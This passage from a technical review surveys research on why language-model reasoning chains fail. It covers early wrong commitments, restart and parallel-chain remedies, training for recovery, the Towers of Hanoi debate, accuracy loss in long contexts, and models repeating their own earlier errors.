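A failed chain need not contain a mistake in its first 15%, and the LeaP study did not check whether its failed chains did. In one example, a rhombus has its corners on a hyperbola, and the task is to find the largest number that is always below the square of a certain diagonal. In the failed beginning, the model misread this as a search for an upper limit on the square. In one continuation, it dropped the misreading and looked for a lower limit, but it made a different error and answered 80 instead of 480. An answer of 80 would require that diagonal to lie along the axis of the hyperbola, in which case the other diagonal would miss the curve.

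Chen, Yu and colleagues collected 6,000 chains from four models on 1,500 problems that at least one of the models got wrong, and split each chain into paragraphs. Another language model, GLM-4.7, then marked the earliest wrong commitment, or "trap". They define a trap as an erroneous assumption, unjustified leap or improper simplification that restricts the reasoning after it, and exclude minor arithmetic slips. In a sample of 484 failures, 89% contained a trap, and 44.4% of the traps were in the first fifth of the chain. Two people reviewed 100 of the labels, with 93% agreement.

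The 89% figure is good evidence that most of these failures involved a wrong idea rather than a stray miscalculation, but it is weak evidence of how hard that idea was for the model to abandon. GLM-4.7 was given the correct answer, and with hindsight it is often possible to find some assumption that led away from it. A failed chain has also, by definition, not escaped. Some labels also contradicted the outcomes. Among 4,680 usable chains, GLM-4.7 labeled 406 as stuck in a trap although their final answers were right, and 343 as having escaped although their answers were wrong. The researchers excluded these chains from their training data.

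Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in their ACL paper, *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, that errors were even more concentrated near the start of the chain. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro judge each paragraph of chains that the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation had written for competition problems. More than 85% of the transitions from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30% of the chain, and 43.5% of the failed chains contained exactly one invalid paragraph. After the error, the text usually stayed coherent and continued at length, so failed chains were much longer than successful ones.

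That extra length affects the percentages. A mistake at token 2,000 is halfway through a 4,000-token chain but only a fifth of the way through a 10,000-token one. If models keep writing because they are on a wrong path, their errors will look early as a percentage of the chain, even if they are not early in tokens. The same applies to the traps that Chen, Yu and colleagues located.

Zhu and colleagues also measured entropy, which rose sharply in the paragraph where the reasoning went wrong. The model was therefore often uncertain at that point and gave some probability to other continuations. The researchers returned to the last valid paragraph and sampled several alternatives. In just over 20% of the failures, at least one alternative reached the right answer, which shows that some failures depend on an unlucky choice at a single point. In the remaining cases, the model failed again from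 the valid prefix. The wrong paragraph had been removed, so it cannot have caused these repeated failures. The model either lacked the ability to solve the problem or tended to make the same kind of mistake every time.

### Whether failed beginnings only mark harder cases

Failed chains come more often from hard questions, which could by itself explain why the model does badly when it continues from their beginnings. The best designs rule this out by comparing accuracy with and without the beginning on the same questions. Kim and colleagues also used easy questions, which the model answered correctly in at least 121 of 128 attempts. By adjusting how much of a rare failed chain the model continued from, they could typically lower its success rate on such a question to around one half.

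A subtler form of selection is harder to rule out. The beginning of a chain can lower its chance of success without containing any error, because it uses a valid but laborious method, such as coordinates where a short geometric argument would do. If traps are distributed as Chen, Yu and colleagues found, more than half of failed chains have no wrong commitment in their first 15%, so part of the LeaP result may well come from laborious methods.

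In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) avoided this problem by inserting text they knew to be useless. They interrupted a model's chain, added the opening fifth of its reasoning about a different question, and had it continue. On questions that every model in the comparison had solved in all eight undisturbed attempts, average accuracy across 15 open-weight models fell from 100% to 74.9% in mathematics and to 59.1% in programming. Since the questions were easy and the inserted text was unrelated to them, the text must have caused the loss. However, reasoning about the wrong question is a cruder disturbance than a plausible false assumption, and a model that ignores the first may still accept the second.

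A high benchmark score does not show how well a model will recover from a bad prefix. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest mathematics scores of the 15 models but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller and weaker model, recovered 98.4% of the time.

### Cutting the chain before the mistake

If the wrong commitment does the damage, deleting it should help more than asking the model to think again. Chen, Yu and colleagues built a system called TAAR (trap-aware adaptive restart) on this idea. A fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model reads the chain and predicts where the wrong commitment, or trap, begins and how likely the reasoning model is to escape unaided. If the predicted chance of escape is at least 60%, TAAR leaves the chain alone. If it is between 10% and 60%, TAAR deletes everything from the start of the trap onwards and has the reasoning model continue from the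 cut. If it is 10% or less, TAAR makes the same cut and also either raises the temperature to 1 or adds a one-sentence instruction to rethink the problem from scratch.

On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, 17.5% of restarts from the trap reached the right answer, compared with 6.7% when the researchers cut the chain later, where the model was checking its work, and 4.3% when they cut it at random points. The 8-billion-parameter model showed the same order, with 16.5%, 10.4% and 7.3%. These figures support the idea that later reflection works less well than removing the assumption, but more than four in five restarts from the trap still failed. An earlier cut also keeps less of a failed chain, which should raise accuracy wherever the mistake is.

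Comparing TAAR with fixed cuts at 25%, 50% or 75% of the chain is a fairer test of its ability to find the trap. Over four benchmarks, TAAR averaged 56.4% on the 4-billion-parameter model, against 54.1% for the best fixed cut, and 73.9% on the 20-billion-parameter model, against 73.1%. Knowing where the mistake is seems to help only a little.

The next table compares TAAR with ordinary sampling on five mathematics and science benchmarks and shows the share of each model's failures that contained a trap.

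| Model | Failures with a trap | Accuracy, ordinary sampling | Accuracy with TAAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 92.9% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 91.7% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.0% | 67.0% | 68.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The 8-billion-parameter model gained 4.6 points, while the 120-billion-parameter model lost 1.4. Chen, Yu and colleagues suggest that many of a strong model's prefixes are nearly correct, so a restart can throw away useful work. Restarting the 20-billion-parameter model at every detected trap, whatever the chance of escape, lowered its average score on four of the benchmarks from 71.5% with no intervention to 69.1%. TAAR also used 31% more tokens than ordinary sampling.

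Zhu and colleagues' system, GUARD, intervenes while the model is still writing. When a paragraph opens with unusually high entropy, GUARD generates three continuations of 200 tokens each: the most likely one, one that begins with "Wait," and one that begins with "Let me reconsider:". It keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. Near the end of the token budget, GUARD instead stops the reasoning as soon as the model writes "Wait". Average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 51.3% to 59.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 61.8% to 71.3% for QwQ-32B.

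Much of that gain evidently came from making the model finish in time, and may have little to do with escaping from early errors. When the researchers switched off the late stop, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 53.0%, only 1.7 points above its accuracy without GUARD. All chains had a limit of 10,000 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, and a chain that reached the limit without an answer counted as wrong.

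The wording of an interruption may matter less than whether it appears in the model's own reasoning or in a user's message. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) took failed chains by Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026 problems, cut them at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the chains they show, the success rate was high for early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. Adding "Wait", "Hmm", even "turtle", or an instruction to try another way at the cut made hardly any difference. The same words worked much better when the researchers ended the model's turn and added them as a new user message. This may be because the model treats a short phrase inside its own reasoning as part of that reasoning, but a user's message as something to act on.

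Their correction system, UPTURN, first estimates whether a chain has gone wrong. If so, a very small trained network chooses a paragraph break at which to cut, and the model continues after a new user message, "Resolve this concisely." Across four models and six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.3%. As with GUARD, part of this increase probably comes from chains that had reached their length limit, since UPTURN intervenes in any chain that lacks an answer and tells the model to be concise. The starting accuracy was also low. Qwen3-8B solved 35.8% of AIME 2024 problems here, whereas Li and Goyal, who allowed 32,000 tokens, measured an average of 79.1% for the same model on five mathematics benchmarks that included AIME 2024.

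### Sharing work between chains

LeaP leaves the bad prefix in place and adds reasoning from other chains. Several chains work on the same question in parallel, and every few thousand tokens each one summarizes its progress in at most 256 tokens. Each chain then receives a few of the others' summaries, usually those least similar to its own, and continues with them in its context. If a chain contains a false assumption, its context now also includes reasoning without that assumption, so the model can notice the disagreement and respond to it.

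When chains were given failed beginnings, exchanging summaries reduced the accuracy gap of the 14-billion-parameter model from 19.9 to 7.8 points. Even when every chain began with the first 30% of a failed one, exchanging summaries raised accuracy from 28.8% to 41.9%. Presumably the chains had gone wrong in different ways, or some had recovered and their summaries could help the others. With no fixed beginnings, QwQ-32B improved from 67.4% to 72.0% on average over four benchmarks, using a similar number of tokens. Choosing summaries at random instead of choosing the least similar ones gave 71.8%, so the selection method mattered little.

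The timing of the exchange mattered more. After reading summaries that disagreed with them, chains changed direction in 13% of cases at 4,000 tokens, 18% at 8,000 and only 6% at 24,000. The later drop is consistent with a longer prefix having a stronger hold, although chains still running at 24,000 tokens may be on harder problems. Some chains also used the exchange poorly. Small models wrote summaries that left out important results, and in one case QwQ-32B concluded that it was working alone and ignored the other chains.

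ParaThinker keeps the chains separate until the final answer. Each starts with its own control token, which training has linked to a distinct line of reasoning, and the model can't use one chain while generating another. When the first chain finishes, the system stops the others, and the model writes a final answer using all of them. An early mistake in one chain can therefore affect the final answer but not the other chains.

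The 1.5-billion-parameter version averaged 63.2% on four mathematics benchmarks with eight chains of up to 16,000 tokens, while the original model averaged 49.8% with a single chain of up to 128,000 tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 77.0% and 68.9%. Lengthening the single chain beyond 32,000 tokens had almost no effect. Most of the improvement came from using eight chains. A simple majority vote over eight ordinary chains scored 60.4% and 76.4%, so merging the chains added 2.8 points for the smaller model and 0.6 for the larger.

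Merging chains also required special training. When Wen and colleagues pasted eight finished chains into the context of the original small model and asked for a conclusion, accuracy dropped to 35.7%, well below that of a single chain. They attribute this to how the model represents positions in a very long text.

### Training models to go back

All of these remedies work from outside the model. The alternative is to train the model to recover more often by itself. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) points out that the usual examples of reasoning contain only the polished path to the solution, without the failed attempts that came before. Razied made much the same complaint about human text in general.

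Wei and Kim (2026) proved a version of this in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*. They represent reasoning as a search for a path through a graph with dead ends. A model fine-tuned only on the shortest correct paths does not learn to backtrack efficiently, but a model trained by RLVR does, because it runs into dead ends during training. The RLVR model needs exponentially less computation to find a path. Another model can then learn to backtrack by imitating the RLVR model's chains, including their dead ends. The proof concerns an idealised graph, but it shows that adding more examples of the shortest correct paths would not fix the problem.

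Experiments with real models support the same conclusion. Li and Goyal found that reinforcement learning could substantially improve recovery where further fine-tuning on examples had stopped helping. They also found that distilled models inherit their teacher's weakness in recovering, even when trained only on the teacher's correct chains.

Kim and colleagues trained a model on the beginnings of failed reasoning chains. They collected 2,147 questions that the model nearly always answered correctly, found a rare failed chain for each, and cut it at a point from which the model still succeeded about half of the time. They then started reinforcement learning from these partial chains instead of from the questions alone. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, whereas ordinary training on the same questions left it almost unchanged at 40.7%. The trained model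 also lost less accuracy when it had to continue from the first 30% of a failed chain, 6.5 points compared with 12.0 for the original model.

Higher accuracy alone does not explain the better recovery. A comparison model that Kim and colleagues trained on moderately hard questions averaged 44.0%, nearly the same as the model trained on failures, but lost 16.9 points when it had to continue from a failed beginning. However, the model trained on failures also benefited less from a good beginning. With 30% of a successful chain in place, it gained 12.1 points, while the original model gained 20.0. The training seems to have made the model rely somewhat less on all earlier steps, including correct ones. An ideal method would teach it to tell good prefixes from bad ones.

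Other methods differ mainly in what the model learns to do after a failure. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) cuts failed chains at an intermediate step, samples new continuations, and trains the model on the successful ones as examples of how to recover. *Search, Fail, Recover* gives the model an explicit action for backtracking, in addition to continuing or finishing. During training, task-specific checkers identify dead ends, and the model learns to return to the latest point from which it can still complete the solution. This is closer to what TAAR does from outside the model, but it needs a reliable checker for the task.

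### Self-correction and newer models

Chen, Yu and colleagues concentrate on failures, but their data also include many chains that recovered from a trap, or wrong commitment. Their final data set includes chains for 200 problems that only one of the four models got wrong. At most 200 of those chains can have a wrong answer, yet 313 contain a trap, so at least 113 reached the correct answer despite one. Recovery was also more common after early traps. When the trap was in the first fifth of the chain, 16% to 20% of continuations succeeded, compared with 10% to 11% when it was in the last fifth. An early mistake may affect more of the text, but the model also has more room to find it.

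A model may even recover from an error without showing the recovery in its reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 study, inserted mistakes into the reasoning chains of DeepSeek-R1 models on grade-school problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, the final answer was right although the mistake remained uncorrected in the chain. The models explicitly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of cases. Studies that have a judge read the chain could therefore miss many recoveries, at least on easy problems where the model can work out the answer again at the end.

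Nearly all of these results come from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Many of them are distilled, and may be worse at recovery than models that went through reinforcement learning themselves. The largest model in any of the prefix experiments was GPT-OSS-120B, for which traps were somewhat less common and restarting did not help. None of the experiments included a leading model of 2026, and outsiders would find it hard to add one, because cutting and resuming a chain requires access to the raw reasoning, which companies such as OpenAI do not show to users.

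The closest evidence on a recent commercial model concerns actions rather than reasoning steps. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected errors that AI agents had made while using software, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. The software reports success in such a case, so the agent gets no warning, much as a false assumption may produce no contradiction. Twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, took over immediately after the errors. The best model completed only 16% of recoveries unaided, and 27% when given an explanation of the error and guidance on how to repair it.

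To meet the full standard, the agent had to fix the error, finish the task and leave other data intact. In customer-service tasks, it also had to tell the user what had happened. Some errors could not be fixed. With guidance, GPT-6.1-sol recovered from 13 of 18 customer-service errors that the researchers knew to be fixable. Finding the error was often not the main obstacle. In one of the three test environments, telling models that they had made an error, or even which action was wrong, changed almost nothing. Guidance on the repair raised corrections from 10 to 70 in 228 attempts, but only 37 of those attempts met the full standard.

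## How reasoning suffers as the context fills up

A chain of thought can also fail without an early mistake, because the context has grown too long. The hard limit is the size of the context window, where the chain is cut off. But accuracy often falls well before that point, even when everything in the window is correct. This soft limit is harder to measure, but it matters more in practice because most chains end long before the window is full.

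### The hard limit

Leading models can accept far more text than they can generate in one response. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with a maximum of 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same output maximum for the newest Claude models. A single response, including its reasoning, can therefore fill only about an eighth of the window.

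The Towers of Hanoi puzzle shows how quickly a simple task can exceed these limits. A stack of n disks, with the largest at the bottom, stands on one of three pegs. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To do this, the solver moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the other disks back on top of it. This takes M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 moves, which works out to 2^n − 1. The table assumes ten tokens per move.

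| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |
| 17 | 131,071 | 1,310,710 |

The solution for 15 disks takes roughly 330,000 tokens. It fits into a window of one million tokens, but a model would have to spread it over three responses. The solution for 17 disks does not fit into the window. Larger limits help very little, since doubling the maximum output from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens raises the largest feasible puzzle only from 12 disks to 13.

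### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, this arithmetic became central to an argument about whether reasoning models can reason. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), tested models on Towers of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The researchers increased the size of each puzzle, sampled 25 solutions per size and checked every move with a simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero.

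More surprisingly, the reasoning models began to write less near the puzzle size at which accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Accuracy on Towers of Hanoi also collapsed at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution algorithm, so that the model only had to carry it out.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the experiment confused failing to solve the puzzle with being unable, or declining, to write out thousands of moves. One model had stopped partway, writing that the pattern continues and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise estimate, but the result does show that these models could produce the algorithm. Lawsen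 also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat, have no solution. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs cannot all cross under the rules.

The objection about token limits is weaker than it first appeared. Lawsen originally calculated that a model would exhaust 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, which matched the observed collapse almost exactly. This assumed that the model repeats the whole list of moves at every step, so that the token count grows with the square of the number of moves. Readers noticed that models don't do this on large puzzles, and Lawsen's corrected estimate is 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before this and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of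 Thinking"*, also calculate a limit of about 13 disks and say that it corresponds to the failures Apple reported, but those began at seven or eight.

Shojaee and colleagues replied in an appendix to a revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking*. They dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs. They argued that the remaining failures were unrelated to the token limit because the first wrong move came early, whereas a model that merely stopped writing would leave a correct but incomplete list of moves. The first wrong move came after about 40 of the 255 moves with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten disks.

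Later experiments with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle also suggest that running out of tokens doesn't fully explain why models fail. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no model reached the 30,000-token budget. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each time from the current position of the disks. Every response was short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks.

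However, none of this shows that the models reached a limit of reasoning itself. Khan and colleagues note that small errors on each move would compound and could produce the same collapse. Shojaee and colleagues report in their appendix that DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks, which allows a rough check. If its chance of error was the same on every move, it got each move right about 99.3% of the time. By LeCun's formula, it would then solve 43% of puzzles with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. This looks like a sudden collapse because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

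Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out compounding errors as the explanation by setting the temperature to zero, and the collapse remained. But at temperature zero a model still makes a wrong move whenever that move is the most likely one, so errors can still compound. Asking for a few moves at a time doesn't remove the problem either, since every batch has to be right.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10 disks. A constant error rate does not fully explain this difference. The error rate seems to depend on the size of the puzzle from the start, when the chain is still short.

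The river crossings also show that the length of a puzzle's solution is a poor guide to its difficulty. The models Apple tested mostly failed the puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved crossings with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which take up to 200 moves, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the difficulty of these smaller puzzles to how few valid solutions they have.

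The Apple result still supports a narrower claim than the paper's title, which is that models of early 2025 could not reliably write out a few hundred simple, dependent moves, even with enough tokens and a known algorithm. With a code interpreter, they often didn't have to. Khan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini, working in text alone, failed at a river crossing with five pairs and in some cases wrongly declared such puzzles impossible. When it could run code, it solved one with 20 pairs after simulating its first plan and finding an error.

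### Why accuracy could fall earlier

One proposed cause of the soft limit is that attention spreads over more tokens. To produce the next token, a model looks up earlier text through many small units called attention heads. Each head gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. Suppose that one relevant token scores g points higher than N irrelevant tokens, which all have the same score. Its weight is then

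w = e^g / (e^g + N)

With g = 10, the relevant token receives 96% of the weight among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. To keep the weight constant, g has to grow with the logarithm of N. The effect may be weaker than this, because a model can learn to separate relevant from irrelevant tokens more sharply and it combines the results of many heads.

Another possible cause is that models get little practice at relating tokens that are hundreds of thousands of positions apart, because developers typically train them mostly on relatively short texts and add longer ones towards the end. The content of the extra text can also cause errors, for example when a document contains several similar figures and the model uses the wrong one.

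The best-known early evidence comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023), which found that models used information best when it was near the beginning or end of a long input, and less well when it was in the middle. This is mainly a retrieval failure, in which the model does not use a fact that is in its input. Many developers responded by testing whether a model could find a single sentence hidden in a long document, but a model that passes this test may still reason poorly about what it finds.

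According to the summary in Serval's *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Du and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that performance fell with length even when the added tokens were only blank space or were masked so that the model could not attend to them. Masked tokens receive no attention weight, so the loss in that case cannot be explained by the added tokens distracting the model or taking attention away from the relevant text. Masked tokens do still push the relevant passages further apart or further along in the context, so position is the most plausible remaining cause.

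### Less checking in a longer context

A longer input can also change how much a model reasons. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models the same problems with and without unrelated text. In one condition, a long extract from Shakespeare's plays preceded the problem. In another, the model had answered a different problem earlier in the conversation. The next table shows the effect of the Shakespeare extract across 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems.

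| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, with extract | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, with extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

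In the reasoning chains that Rodionov and colleagues read, the model briefly dismissed the extract as irrelevant and went on to solve the problem, so it did not seem confused. It reached a first candidate answer only slightly sooner than usual, but then stopped much earlier instead of checking its work.

To test whether the extract caused this, the researchers took nearly finished chains by Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. 21% of the chains ended within those 64 tokens when only the problem came before the chain, compared with 46% when an unrelated 16,000-token extract was added. The word "Wait" also appeared half as often with the extract. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the difference must come from the extract. The model also rated its confidence higher when the extract was present. It gave its highest confidence score to 85% of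 the chains first written with the extract when the extract was still in place, and to 41% when it was removed.

Adding only a few hundred tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on an easier set of problems, so neither spread-out attention nor unfamiliar positions explain this well. Rodionov and colleagues suspect that the tendency to check work depends on the prompt resembling those used in training, but they do not explain what happens inside the network.

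Reasoning can become much shorter with little loss of accuracy. The largest reduction in length, 74%, occurred when Gemini 3 Flash Preview answered graduate-level science questions after an earlier problem in the same conversation. Its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. In mathematics, the losses were mostly on medium and hard problems, where there are more errors for additional checking to catch.

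Lost checking seems to account for only part of the damage. When the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to Gemma's chains, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the extract still present and to 71.8% with it removed, close to the original 72.7%. The same reasoning and instruction thus worked better in a shorter context. For Qwen3.5-27B, removing the extract made less difference (69.3% against 68.5%), and accuracy stayed well below the original 74.5%.

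Fine-tuning on examples with irrelevant text had a similar outcome. It brought the reasoning chains of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, almost back to their usual length, but the model's accuracy after 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation was still 89.8%, compared with 96.1% for the problems alone. Training a model to write more checks seems easier than making those checks effective in a long context.

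### Losing count

Most of these experiments placed one block of text before a single problem. Serval instead tested a task of 400 very easy steps, with the model's own answers kept in the context. Qwen3-8B, without a chain of thought, received one record at a time. It had to write how many records it had processed, copy a code, add two numbers and copy a random token. If the code had already appeared, it had to report a duplicate instead.

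When left undisturbed, the model never lost count in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps. Its additions and copied codes were about as reliable at the end of a run as at the beginning, although the data do not exclude a small decline. Only recognising duplicates, the part of the task that depended on distant text, got clearly worse. In runs with no such error so far, the chance of one rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The model still recognised codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier just as well, but it missed a quarter of those from 150 steps earlier and reported far more new codes as duplicates.

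Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The model now lost count in all 20 runs, while its arithmetic hardly changed. The result was the same on a second computer. Length is very unlikely to be the reason. Each block appeared only in the current message, not in the history, so the prompts were only 14% longer than before, about 6,700 tokens at step 100, and even the longest prompt in the study filled 60% of the window. The block separated the new record from the model's last line, where it had to find the previous count, and this seems to have been enough to make it lose count.

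Adding relevant text, in the form of a list of all codes seen so far, reduced errors in recognising duplicates but made the model lose count in every run, and sooner than the irrelevant block did. A short, exact reminder of the count before each record helped. In a follow-up with the irrelevant block, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none with it. The reminder came from an external program that had the correct count. Once the model had written a wrong count, it rarely recovered by itself, because it continued from its own last answer.

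The experiment used a small, compressed model without a chain of thought, and a larger one might cope better. It is still a useful warning for developers who add instructions or search results to each step of a long task, because a single overall score would not have shown which part of the task the model did worse on when text was added.

### Copying the input instead of reasoning

When the relevant facts are scattered through a long document, a model has to search for them, and its reasoning may get longer. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Copy Less, Ground More* that much of this extra reasoning is text copied from the prompt. They tested seven models on arithmetic problems that required 10 to 20 operations, with the necessary numbers hidden among irrelevant descriptions in prompts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. They measured copying as the share of sequences of n consecutive tokens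 in the reasoning that also occur in the prompt.

The share of three-token sequences that were copied rose from 20.0% at 8,000 tokens to 29.7% at 64,000 for Claude Opus 4.5, the model that copied least, and from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen3.5-Plus. Part of this increase may not reflect copying, because a longer prompt contains more short phrases that a model could use by chance. Ten-token sequences are much less likely to match by chance, and for Qwen3.5-9B more than half of them were copies at 64,000 tokens.

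Heavy copying was associated with wrong answers. When fewer than 40% of its ten-token sequences were copies, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 55% to 64% of the time and used about 21,000 reasoning tokens. Above that level, accuracy dropped to 11% and then to zero, while the reasoning grew to more than 58,000 tokens. The pattern held among problems with the same number of operations, so longer problems do not fully explain it. Copying could still be a symptom of failure rather than a cause, since a model that cannot find the right numbers may copy more while it searches for them.

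What the model copied mattered as well. Correct answers came from chains that reproduced more of the relevant passages and less of the filler, and the same was true of five of the six other models. Fang and colleagues turned this into a training method called GEAR, which changes the reward in reinforcement learning:

reward = correctness + α × (overlap with relevant text) − β × (overlap with irrelevant text)

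Correctness is 1 or 0, and the constants α and β weight the two kinds of overlap. Rewarding relevant text alone would not be enough, because a model could earn the reward by copying everything. To use the method on ordinary documents, the researchers selected a few passages, then had a language model write a question that those passages alone could answer, so they knew in advance which text was relevant.

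GEAR was tested on three Qwen3.5 models trained on 3,200 examples. On five other benchmarks, it improved average scores by up to 4.6 points over reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, with larger gains at longer contexts. The models also copied less and wrote shorter reasoning chains. These results are better evidence that indiscriminate copying does some harm than the correlation is, but the reward also trains the model to pick out relevant text, which would help even if copying were harmless.

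### Long problems compared with separate ones

A benchmark that combines many steps in one long problem does not by itself measure the effect of length. *R-Horizon* links interdependent problems into one task that a model has to solve in sequence. If a model solves each of five such problems 90% of the time when they are given separately, we should expect it to solve all five in sequence 59% of the time, even if length does no harm. Only a result below 59% would be evidence of a further loss.

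Rodionov and colleagues put two unrelated olympiad problems into one message, so an error in one could not spoil the data for the other. Average accuracy was still 10 to 20 points lower than when each problem was sent separately, and all five models used fewer tokens per problem. Since the two problems together are short, the drop in accuracy again has little to do with the size of the context window.

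In *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim gave eight reasoning models logic problems written in Prolog, a language for stating facts and rules. As the number of dependent deductions grew, every model's performance fell to chance. The hardest problems required 22 deductions and took up 62,000 tokens, a small fraction of the million that the leading models accept. Harder problems had more text as well as more deductions, so the results do not show how much of the decline was due to length.

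The newest models do much better on documents of similar length when the questions require less deduction. Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* tests whether models can find and combine information in documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 leads with 88.7%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3%. The inputs fill at most a tenth of a million-token window, so these scores provide little evidence of how well models reason when more of the window is full.

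## How models repeat mistakes already in their context

Long contexts can lower a language model's accuracy even when everything in them is correct, and mistakes in the context lower it further. A model makes more errors after seeing its own earlier ones, an effect called self-conditioning. The usual explanation is that models learn in training to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, and a page of sums full of mistakes probably continues with another mistake.

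A simple calculation shows how much earlier errors could affect a model's next answer. Suppose a model has learned that 99% of worked exercises come from careful writers, who get 1% of answers wrong, and the other 1% from careless writers, who get half of them wrong. After ten correct answers, it should predict about a 1% chance that the next is wrong. If two of the ten were wrong, the chance rises to about 6%, and if four were wrong, to about 50%. These are good predictions about the text, but a model that follows them when producing its own answers will make more errors when its context already contains some.

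*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes the effect with a simple formula. If q is the error rate when all earlier steps are correct, and each earlier error adds c to the chance of another, the error rate at step t is about

q × (1 + c)^(t − 1)

With q = 1% and c = 0.05, it reaches 11% by step 50. The formula is only a rough guide, and its constants do not come from data.

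Self-conditioning starts only after the first error, so it cannot lower the probability that a chain contains no errors, which is the probability LeCun's formula describes. It makes the steps after an error less reliable, which makes recovery harder.

### A running sum over many turns

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measures self-conditioning with a task that only requires the model to carry out given steps, without planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. If the user names "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

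The researchers ran seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, 100 times each and without written reasoning. All but the two smallest almost always got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over many turns, but they had trouble when they also had to keep a running total.

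A second measure, turn accuracy, counts a reply as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A mistake therefore counts against only the turn in which it occurs. Turn accuracy still fell as the conversation went on, which means the model made new mistakes more often in later turns.

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with their own, in the same format, and chose what share of them were wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which shows the effect of length. When they put more errors into a history of the same length, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, which shows the effect of the errors.

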